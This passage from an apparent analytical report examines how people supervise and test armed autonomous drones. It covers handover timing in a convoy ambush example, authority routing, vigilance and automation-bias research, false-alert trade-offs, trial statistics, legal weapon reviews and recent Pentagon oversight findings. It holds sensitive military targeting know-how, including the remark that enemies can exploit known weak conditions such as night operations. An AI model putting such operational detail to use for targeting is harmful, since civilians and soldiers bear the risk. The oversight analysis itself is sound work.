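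The drone should confirm which command it received, what it is doing and whether the operator can still reverse it. A message that the command has left her console is not enough. In the forty-second timeline, she decides at 32 seconds and her command takes effect at 34. If the drone's report takes another two seconds to reach her, she sees it at 36. A correction has to leave by 38, so she has only two of her six spare seconds to notice that the drone misunderstood her and stop it. If she ordered it to fire, it may be too late to stop it by the time she sees the report.

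If the operator receives no confirmation of her command to hold fire, she shouldn't assume that the drone is doing so. The display should show the drone's last confirmed state and the fallback action it will take if it never received her command.

### When the operator lacks the authority

The person who sees the alert first may lack the authority to make the decision. Suppose the rules let the drone's operator approve attacks expected to kill up to three civilians, and require a brigade commander's approval above that. Firing at the truck would probably kill eight people on the bus, so she can't approve it, however well she understands the situation.

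Calling the commander would take too long. She needs 18 seconds to notice and understand the alert. If connecting the call takes 4 seconds, explaining takes 10, his decision takes 8 and entering it takes 2, the total is 42 seconds, ten more than she has. He would also have only a ten-second description to decide from. The regional commander who agreed to the Vincennes's attack was in a similar position, because he had no live data link to check what the ship told him.

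The system could instead compare the expected harm with the limit each person can approve and send the alert straight to someone who can approve every option. If the commander gets the message at the same time as the operator, he needs 26 seconds to answer, which is soon enough. But he may be asleep, in a meeting or dealing with another unit, and he has been watching the road less closely than she has. If several convoys need him at once, some will have to wait, and the drones were supposed to remove that delay.

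Uncertain estimates make it harder to route the decision. The message gives a range of 3 to 15 deaths on the bus. Using the lowest figure would leave the decision with the operator, while using the middle or highest would send it to the commander. Using the high end is safer when an attack could kill many people, but it sends more decisions to the commander, who has the least time. The software should also keep the same decision-maker for the rest of the encounter. If the estimate moved back and forth across the limit, authority would otherwise keep changing hands as the truck approached.

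Anyone who receives the alert should be able to order the drone to hold fire, even if only the commander can approve an attack. Holding fire protects the bus but can leave the convoy exposed to the bomb. Before the mission, commanders need to decide who may accept that risk to soldiers and aid workers, because a limit on civilian deaths doesn't specify who may. Otherwise an operator without the authority to fire will in effect decide to hold by waiting for an answer.

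A better solution is to arrange the authority before an alert. For the 20 minutes that the convoy is on a dangerous road, the commander could stay free and watch the feed, or delegate a higher limit to an officer who can. If he can do neither, the message should show the operator "Fire: not available, approval can't arrive in time" in place of a button. She can then spend her 32 seconds on what she is allowed to do, such as warning the convoy or moving it away from the truck.

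## Keeping supervisors able to intervene

A clear handover message helps only if the supervisor is alert, has kept up her skills, and has time to read it. Long quiet periods in drone supervision weaken attention and skill, and a sudden burst of alerts may then leave her no time to use either.

### Why watching is harder than doing

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the basic problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who try to remove the human operator still leave behind the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which usually means the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong.

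People are bad at watching for rare signals. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. With drones, the conflict detector is the alarm, so if it fails to detect a family behind a wall, the supervisor gets no warning.

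Skill also fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet he takes over when something has probably already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily remember what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have the same skills.

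An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks context. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the convoy example, the supervisor has 32 seconds to respond, of which only 15 are for understanding the situation.

Supervisors probably get even less practice when the software hands over only irreconcilable conflicts. The software resolves apparent conflicts by looking again, and ranked conflicts by applying the commander's ranking. The supervisor gets only the cases with no agreed answer, without the easier decisions that might have prepared her for them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

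She also thought that checking a computer's decisions could be an impossible task for a person. The computer works faster and considers more factors, so the person can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. If engineers installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it isn't clear how a person should judge its decisions. This objection is weaker when the drone refers a choice between soldiers and civilians to the supervisor, because more computing power wouldn't settle that choice. It is much stronger when the supervisor has to catch mistakes the drone makes without requesting help.

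### Four hours with little to do

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes two competing explanations for why attention fades. Hancock blames laboratory displays that bore people and take away their sense of control. Real operations may not have these effects. Warm and colleagues think automation makes lapses more likely even with good displays, because it moves people from controlling a system to monitoring it. If Hancock is right, better displays could solve much of the problem.

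Real drone operations can be boring. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, quote a Predator pilot who said that 90 per cent of the job was boredom, such as watching a house for 12 hours until someone walked out.

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants spent almost half the time distracted, and their ability to concentrate declined over the session, but their reactions to events generated by the system generally became faster. Bored people may therefore still respond quickly when something prompts them, which is encouraging for handovers but less so for problems that produce no prompt.

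The best performer concentrated for most of the session. The runner-up was distracted for about a third of it but scored only 1 per cent lower, because he switched his attention back often enough to step in when the automation needed help. The results suggest that some people can manage distraction well, but not that distracting a supervisor would improve her performance. MIT News went too far in reporting that operators performed better with a little distraction, since the top scorer was one of the more attentive participants.

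Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to produce this kind of switching with chimes. Nine MIT students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. The chimes were meant to prompt the students to look back at the screen, and their frequency rose and fell in a regular cycle. The chimes produced no reliable improvement, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some students were already watching the screen and couldn't understand why the chimes were sounding.

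This was a weak test of the remedy, because the students were distracted only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in a similar earlier study. The chimes seemed to help the most distracted student, but one person is very little evidence. The required tasks would have kept the students busy for 2.1 per cent of the time, but they were busy for 14.6 per cent, partly because they made unnecessary changes such as moving search areas. Such changes may relieve boredom harmlessly in a simulation, but with armed drones they could leave part of a convoy unprotected.

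### How many drones one person can supervise

A formula originally developed for ground robots gives an upper limit on the number of vehicles one person can supervise:

Number of vehicles = NT / IT + 1

NT is the neglect time, or how long she can leave a vehicle alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. IT is the interaction time, or how much attention it needs at each contact. If she can leave each drone for 60 seconds and each contact takes 15, she can attend to four other drones before returning to the one she started with:

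60 / 15 + 1 = 5

Each drone takes 15 seconds of the supervisor's time in every 75, or 20 per cent, so five drones leave her no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance became significantly worse when people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. On that basis, she should supervise only three drones.

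Cummings and Mitchell's own criticism of the formula is that it ignores the time vehicles spend waiting for attention. They add a waiting time, WT:

Number of vehicles = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Suppose each contact involves another 15 seconds of waiting, including the time the supervisor needs to regain the picture after looking at a different drone. The limit is then:

60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3

They tested the idea on 12 people, nine of them serving officers or trainees in a reserve officer programme. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, in two 30-minute sessions with either 7 or 13 events that required a change of plan. The software gave one of four levels of help, with three people at each level. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is human-on-the-loop control. The researchers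 measured three kinds of delay, averaged here across all levels:

| Cause of delay | What was happening | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The person was working on the drone's problem | 81.5 seconds |
| Queue | The drone was waiting while the person dealt with another | 35.0 seconds |
| Lost situation awareness | The drone needed attention, but the person hadn't realised | 263.7 seconds |

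Most of the waiting happened because nobody had noticed the problem. In a typical case, a drone flew into a threat area while its supervisor did nothing. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the formula, the estimated number of drones one person could supervise in the busier session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of help. Even with the veto system it fell by 36 per cent, so letting the drones fire by themselves didn't remove the limits on human attention.

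A tool that gives supervisors useful work can distract them from something more important. One level of help, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, did more harm than good. People became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and in the busier session they couldn't effectively control the four they had.

With only three people at each level, these percentages are rough. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the delays in the table aren't estimates for a real mission. But they show why counting only active work time can make a supervisor's job look much easier than it is.

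Average workload can also hide conflicts that happen at the same time. Suppose each of six drones raises one alert an hour, and the supervisor needs 26 seconds for each, as on the convoy road. She spends 156 seconds an hour on alerts, or about 4 per cent of her time, so she seems able to handle many more drones. If the alerts come at random, the chance that another arrives while she is dealing with one is also only about 4 per cent. But if a single ambush triggers all six at once, she can answer only one within her 32 seconds, even though the average is still six alerts an hour.

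Cummings and Mitchell's model assumes that the vehicles are independent, which isn't true in an ambush. An average neglect time is misleading for the same reason. A drone may need no attention for 59 minutes and then need an answer within 40 seconds, and an average of about an hour doesn't prepare a supervisor to respond that quickly.

### Accepting bad advice

Even a supervisor with enough time may accept a machine's mistake. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether military aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary.

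After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden plane. They gave an answer and then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which they could accept or reject. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied the description of its source, which was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

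Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

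These figures measure reliance on AI, which isn't always a mistake, since a person should change a wrong answer when the advice is right. Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake rather than causing one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the plane to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all these trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed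 it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores and background in AI.

The cadets also responded more sensibly than the civilians to information about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the source was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

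Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain these differences, but acknowledge that the experiment can't prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before many people had used AI chatbots. The cadets were young volunteers identifying planes in a short survey. They may do worse after six hours of watching a quiet road.

A bigger limitation for human-on-the-loop control is that the experiment tested only errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. It didn't test errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, a drone fails to detect civilians beside its target, and its supervisor doesn't look for herself.

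Better software may make both errors harder to prevent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an army improved its conflict detector, the detector would make fewer mistakes, but supervisors might catch a smaller share of them.

### Ignoring good alerts

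People can also trust a machine too little. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets were better than civilians at resisting bad AI advice, but they rejected correct advice about as often, in 44.4 per cent of the trials compared with 45.1 per cent for civilians. The researchers note that some participants may have been confident in their own answers rather than distrustful of AI.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a real example, saying that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry doesn't support this account. Aegis couldn't determine the type of aircraft, but the crew did fail to use the system's correct altitude data, which is a similar problem.

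Frequent false alerts give people good reason to distrust a system. In the earlier example, only 18 of the detector's 67 alerts were real. Dismissing a false alert saves the supervisor time and does no harm, so experience encourages her to keep dismissing alerts. If she dismisses half of all alerts without reading them, she will miss about 9 of the 18 real conflicts, plus the 2 the detector missed. The detector still catches 90 per cent of conflicts, but she and the detector together catch only 45 per cent.

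If the supervisor can guess which alerts are false, she would miss fewer real ones. But a covered truck carrying a bomb can look very much like the last 40 without one.

A less sensitive detector might therefore work better. Suppose engineers halve its false alarms to about 25, but it then catches only 80 per cent of real conflicts, or 16 out of 20. If the supervisor reads every alert, she sees those 16 conflicts instead of 9. Testing the detector alone can't show whether she would read them all.

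Bainbridge gave a related warning about giving operators more signals to respond to, a popular cure for boredom. She thought it would be a mistake to add signals by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She also warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. These are arguments from experience, however, and a commander can't use them to determine how many false alerts a supervisor can receive before she begins to ignore real ones.

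### What the remedies cost

Giving each supervisor fewer drones is the best-supported remedy for overload, but it requires more staff. A unit with 30 drones needs six supervisors at a time if each watches five drones, and ten if each watches three. Over a full day of eight-hour shifts, that raises the total from 18 people to 30, before allowing for leave or illness.

Giving each supervisor fewer drones won't cure boredom and could make it worse. The students in Mkrtchyan and colleagues' study had only four vehicles and still had almost nothing they needed to do. It might be better to add supervisors for the dangerous part of a mission, such as the 20 minutes a convoy spends on an exposed road. They would need to start watching before the convoy got there, because someone who joins during an ambush won't have time to understand it.

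If vigilance lasts only about half an hour, supervisors should rotate, but each new supervisor needs time to learn the situation. If that takes 15 minutes and her attention lasts 30, she may have only 15 good minutes in charge. The unit would then need two people watching at all times, one in charge and one preparing to take over. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because learning the situation is probably less tiring than passive watching. None of the experiments described here tested rotation, and Mastracchio and colleagues found that reactions became faster over four hours, which is a reason not to treat half an hour as a strict limit. Commanders should also avoid changing supervisors just as a convoy enters a dangerous area.

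Supervisors can counter the loss of skill by rehearsing conflicts between objectives. Bainbridge recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that isn't practical, use a simulator. Fast, accurate responses require frequent practice on a realistic simulator. Ten six-minute rehearsals a month, including discussion, would take each supervisor an hour, though building the simulator and writing new scenarios would take much more work.

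The scenarios need variety, because nobody can simulate a problem that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore wants training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Some rehearsals for drone supervisors should include wrong recommendations, and others a conflict that raises no alert. Kahn and colleagues' results are at least consistent with training reducing automation bias, although Hawley's long experience with Patriot led him to doubt that training could make supervision reliable. Units should run the rehearsals on a simulator that can't send commands to armed drones, so that nobody mistakes a real attack for practice.

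A forced pause might make the supervisor wait before confirming an attack, or give her own judgment before she sees the software's. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias make people think critically about the output and check it independently. But everyone in the aircraft experiments gave an answer before seeing the advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer afterward. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the pause helped.

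On the convoy road, the supervisor has six spare seconds, so a five-second pause would leave her one second. Pauses are much more practical for a strike planned an hour ahead. A pause also needs to give people something to think about. Plant managers used to make operators write regular logs to keep their attention on the controls, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Too much checking can also do harm. She cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

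A second reviewer could be a powerful safeguard if the two people judge independently. If each followed wrong advice 18 per cent of the time, as the civilians did, and either could stop the attack, both would make the mistake only about 3 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher because they would probably share the same video and the same misleading label. The people who watched the car in Kabul had colleagues watching with them, and they still misjudged it.

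Reviewers should answer before they hear each other's opinions. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time in response to a well-tested AI system and about 24 per cent of the time in response to a well-trained human analyst. A confident colleague can be at least as persuasive as a machine, so a reviewer who knows someone has already approved an attack may add little protection.

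This remedy doubles the number of reviewers. If they work one after the other, the review takes 52 seconds instead of 26, which is far too long for the convoy. If they work at the same time, they can both answer within 32 seconds, but they won't have time to discuss a disagreement, so the commander needs to decide beforehand whose answer counts. Letting either reviewer stop an attack also makes mistaken vetoes more common. If each wrongly blocks 10 per cent of necessary attacks, the two together would block about 19 per cent, leaving more soldiers exposed to the attackers.

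## Testing the handover before the system is fielded

The figures in the forty-second timeline are guesses until someone measures them. A unit may plan for three drones per supervisor, a 26-second response and a fallback of holding fire, but it needs to know how often that arrangement fails with its own software and people. US policy requires realistic testing before an autonomous weapon enters service, but that general requirement does not specify what to test about a handover.

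A sensible programme starts with the software alone, then adds people, bad conditions and real aircraft one at a time. Finding failures early costs less, and testers can more easily tell what caused them.

### From written scenarios to real missions

Testers begin by writing scenarios, each with an answer key. The key records what is really on the road, the time budget, who has the authority to decide, and whether the conflict is apparent, ranked or irreconcilable. In the convoy case, they could make 24 versions by varying just these four things: whether the side street is open, whether the truck carries a bomb, whether the drone can see the bus, and whether the supervisor has 20, 40 or 80 seconds.

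Some scenarios should contain no conflict, so that testers can count false alerts. Others should recreate the conditions of past disasters, such as a friendly jet whose identification equipment has failed, because a detector that accepts the wrong label for the jet will not report a conflict. People outside the development team should write some of the scenarios and keep them from the developers. Otherwise the engineers may make the system pass the scenarios they have seen without fixing the underlying weakness.

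Next, testers run the detector alone in simulation, thousands of times if necessary, and compare its alerts with the key. They should count an alert as a miss if it comes too late to use. On the convoy road, the steps after detection take 30 of the 40 seconds, so an alert after the first ten is useless even if correct. They also need separate results for scenarios with hidden civilians, because an average over easy and hard scenes would conceal the worst weakness of conflict detection.

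The operators in the next stage should be the soldiers who will use the system, with the same training their unit will give them. In at least some sessions, conflicts should be about as rare as they will be in service. The detector in the earlier example catches 90 per cent of conflicts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other encounters. With 20 conflicts in 1,000 encounters, 27 per cent of its alerts were real. If 500 of the 1,000 were conflicts, it would raise 450 correct alerts and 25 false ones, so about 95 per cent would be real. Operators who read every alert in a test like that may well ignore many of them when conflicts are rare.

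The testers then degrade the link and raise the supervisor's workload, both separately and together. The original handover takes 34 seconds. Adding two seconds of delay in each direction raises that to 38, as does a supervisor who is busy elsewhere for four seconds. The handover stays within its budget with either problem alone, but with both it takes 42 seconds and the supervisor's command arrives too late. Testers should also cut the link halfway through a command and check that the drone takes the fallback action its commander chose.

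Field tests use real aircraft, radios and weather on a closed range, with dummy weapons and stand-in vehicles. They cost too much to run many trials, so they are most useful for checking the simulator. If operators needed 15 seconds to understand the scene in the simulator but need 22 on the range, the extra seven seconds exceed the six-second margin, and most of the earlier timing results are wrong.

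Monitoring after release is hard because a missed conflict produces no alert to review. In the earlier example, the detector raised no alert in 933 encounters and missed a conflict in two of them. Reviewers who checked 100 of those encounters at random would find about 0.2 missed conflicts on average. They would do better to concentrate on encounters near buildings the drone couldn't see into, and on any attack that led to a report of civilian harm. Commanders should also decide before release how many failures would make them restrict or withdraw the system, because it will be much harder to agree on a number once units depend on it.

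### What to measure

Testers can make each of the main measures look better than it should, often without meaning to.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed conflicts | Real conflicts without a usable alert, divided by all real conflicts | Hidden civilians are missing from the scenarios |
| False alerts | Alerts without a real conflict, divided by all alerts | Conflicts are far more common than in service |
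| Handovers in time | Commands that take effect within the time budget, divided by all handovers begun | Testers leave out alerts nobody answered |
| Correct understanding | Decisions by operators who knew the key facts, divided by all decisions | Testers ask once the outcome is known |
| Helpful interventions | Wrong machine actions a person corrected, divided by all wrong machine actions | A high share may represent very few cases |
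| Harmful interventions | Right machine actions a person spoiled, divided by all right machine actions | Nobody counts them |

To measure the operator's understanding, testers can freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask her where the bus is, what the drone will do next and how long she has left to decide. Mica Endsley, whose theory of situation awareness came up earlier, developed this technique. A freeze interrupts the decision, so testers should use it in randomly chosen trials and time the handovers in the rest.

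Harmful interventions matter because a person who can correct a machine can also overrule it when it is right. In simulation, testers can find both kinds by replaying each encounter without the person. Suppose operators correct 80 per cent of a machine's mistakes and spoil 20 per cent of its right actions, over 200 encounters that have an agreed answer:

| | Weaker machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
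| Right without a person | 150 | 190 |
| Mistakes the operators correct | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Right actions they spoil | 30 of 150 | 38 of 190 |
| Right with a person | 160 | 160 |

The operators improve the weaker machine's results and make the better machine's much worse, yet a report that listed only corrections would show a correction rate of 80 per cent for both. The better machine may still need operators, because its ten mistakes might each kill many people while the 38 actions the operators spoil might only cause delays. Testers therefore need to record how much harm each error does as well as the number of errors.

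### Scoring a dilemma

Those sums work only when the encounter has a right answer, as with a wrongly labelled airliner or a conflict between ranked objectives. An irreconcilable conflict has no right answer, and testers who marked "hold fire" as correct would be supplying the ranking that the commander had declined to give.

Testers can score how the operator reached her decision and whether the drone carried it out as she intended. They can check whether she knew which goals conflicted, what the drone couldn't detect, and what harm or loss each option might cause. They can also check whether her choice was lawful and within her authority, and whether she could justify it from what she knew at the time.

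Two operators could then make opposite choices and both pass. One holds fire because she puts the chance of a bomb at only 30 per cent and is sure the bus is full. The other, who has the authority to fire, does so because a police officer has just reported a stolen truck full of explosives. A third operator presses "Cancel" to close the message, and the drone holds fire. She fails even if the truck turns out harmless and everyone on the bus survives.

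Testers should mark each question pass or fail on its own. If they added up the answers, a good explanation could make up for a lack of authority, which is the same fault weighted scores have.

Operators' stated reasons are the weakest part of this method, because people are good at inventing reasons afterwards. Testers should ask for the reason before they reveal the outcome. They can also check it by changing the fact it depends on. If an operator says she held fire because the bus was full, they can show her a similar scene with an empty bus some weeks later. If she still holds fire and gives a different reason, the first one probably wasn't why she held fire.

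A more serious objection is that an operator could know the facts, have authority and explain her choices clearly, yet make choices that nearly everyone else finds appalling. A panel of officers and lawyers who don't know the outcome could therefore judge whether a reasonable commander might have made the same choice. The panel members will sometimes disagree, and the testers should report how often.

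Comparing choices across operators is also useful. If 95 out of 100 make the same choice, the display may be pushing them towards it, or they may share a ranking of the objectives that the commander could have written down. If they split evenly, who lives will depend on which operator is on shift, and the commander ought to know that before the mission.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a handover fails whenever the command comes too late or the operator has misunderstood the situation, and testers see no failures in 300 trials. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent, and it is lower for higher failure rates. The trials therefore support a failure rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

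With no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit:

| Trials | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

If each trial takes six minutes, 300 trials take 30 hours and 3,000 take 300 hours. If supervisors instead work realistic shifts, with one conflict in every four hours of watching, 300 conflicts take 1,200 hours and 3,000 take 12,000 hours. Ten supervisors working full time would need a little over seven months to complete 3,000, and the software would probably have changed by then. The same calculation applies to proposals to certify a weapon instead of keeping a person in control of it.

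The limit holds only if the trials are independent and representative. Replaying one scenario 300 times with the same software is closer to running a single trial. Repeated trials with one person are not fully independent either, because someone who misreads one alert is more likely to misread the next. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If ten operators do 30 trials each and ρ is 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a run without failures, so they have to assume a value or recruit more operators.

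Trials are representative if they resemble the situations the system will encounter in use. Suppose handovers never fail by day but fail in 20 per cent of conflicts at night, and one conflict in ten happens at night. The overall failure rate is then 2 per cent, but daytime trials would show no failures, however many were run.

### Adaptive enemies and new software

An enemy who learns that the system is weaker at night can choose to attack only then, which raises the failure rate from 2 to 20 per cent without any change to the system. Failures also stop being independent, because a ruse that fools one drone will probably fool others running the same software.

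Testers can ask a team to play the enemy and look for weak points. This is well worth doing, but the team's trials don't belong in the statistical sample, because the team searches for failures instead of drawing encounters at random. Its trials can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it will be.

A software update also undermines the earlier trials, because they were done on a version that is no longer in use. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, call the general problem the "lifecycle paradox". Armed forces buy platforms on a timescale of decades, while the software and AI models inside may have to change within days or hours. The logic that enforces rules of engagement can be changed without new hardware, so an update could alter the limits that trigger a handover.

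Strictly, the count of clean trials should reset to zero after each update. Few armed forces would accept 30 hours of trials with operators for every weekly patch, let alone 300. Sofia and colleagues propose continuous testing in simulation and incremental certification, which presumably means building on earlier approvals instead of starting again. They want pilot projects on adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027 and incremental certification between 2027 and 2029. Validation under real operational conditions, with people and machines working together, would come only in 2029 and 2030. The institute offers its own tools and staff for this work, so it has an interest in the plan.

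Retesting only the parts that have changed is risky for a handover, because the parts affect one another through the operator. Even a patch that makes the detector slightly more sensitive changes how many false alerts the operator gets, and so whether she reads the real ones. After any update that affects alerts, the display or the fallback action, testers should at least repeat some of the trials with operators.

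Repeating a test until the system passes can make an unreliable system look reliable. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If its developer makes only trivial changes between attempts and runs the 300 trials up to ten times, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 40 per cent. Whoever approves the system therefore needs to see the results of every attempt, including the failed ones.

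### What a legal review would need to know

Many states also have a legal duty to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that has joined the protocol and studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. States seldom publish their reviews, so outsiders can't easily tell how thorough they are.

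A lawyer reviewing a new bullet can learn most of what matters from the bullet and its intended use, but with a supervised drone, much also depends on the supervisor. Attackers must suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian. If the plan for meeting that duty relies on a person to step in, the lawyer needs evidence that a person can do so.

That evidence includes how often the detector missed conflicts, with hidden civilians counted separately, and what share of handovers finished in time. It should also cover how many drones each supervisor oversaw, how long she had been watching, and how well the link worked. The lawyer also needs to know what the drone does if nobody answers, who may approve each option, and which software version the testers used.

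Legal reviews generally cover a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. But if a unit plans to give a supervisor six drones, the developer can't dismiss her overload as misuse. A useful review would set conditions, such as approving the system for up to three drones per supervisor and requiring a new review if a unit wants more. Lawyers should therefore see the test plan before the trials begin, while they can still ask for missing scenarios.

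### Ten Pentagon AI projects

Public information about how the US military tests its AI is scarce, so a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, is valuable. The GAO's review, published on 14 October 2026, covered ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically or help with tactical decisions. The results appear in the NPR story *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, on the website of the Arizona radio station KJZZ.

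The GAO asked one official from each project about the six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Finding risks isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the other four teams may not have looked as hard. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, which the tenets encourage.

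The last answer matters most for handover, since rare failures may appear only in service. But ten projects are a small sample, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes them as selected cases. Even if the GAO had drawn them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. Most of the officials said they had taken at least first steps to follow them.

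The Pentagon's AI oversight office, which is supposed to help, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The working council on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was being reorganised.

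Another GAO review compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and collect user feedback throughout. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The Navy rejected a recommendation to require continuous user feedback in its test plans, saying that its policy already tells programmes to work with fleet operators. User feedback matters for handover because the test covers the user as well as the system. The GAO also argued that better testing would make procurement faster.

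### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has emphasized speed much more. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memorandum to shorten approvals for systems that detect or stop hostile drones. It covers both weapons and equipment such as passive sensors, and many of these systems may have no autonomous attack mode. But its treatment of reviews is still relevant, because short engagements make drone defence an obvious use for human-on-the-loop control.

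According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should now generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. Once a service has reviewed a system's safety for one configuration and use case, it may not repeat the review unless a significant change has introduced a new risk. Officials can give interim approval if testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

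Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new version sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of through a deputy general counsel. It also drops a line about that deputy's help in coordinating a review before fielding.

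The argument for speed is that a base without a working defence is also in danger. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), task force spokesman Adam Scher says the memorandum treats administrative delay as a risk. This is right in principle, because waiting, like holding fire, isn't always safe. Sharing test data between services also saves work without lowering standards. ExecutiveGov reports that, under the memorandum, a delivered system counts as a success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. The announcement adds that the memorandum doesn't change the rules for using these systems or permit anyone to break the law.

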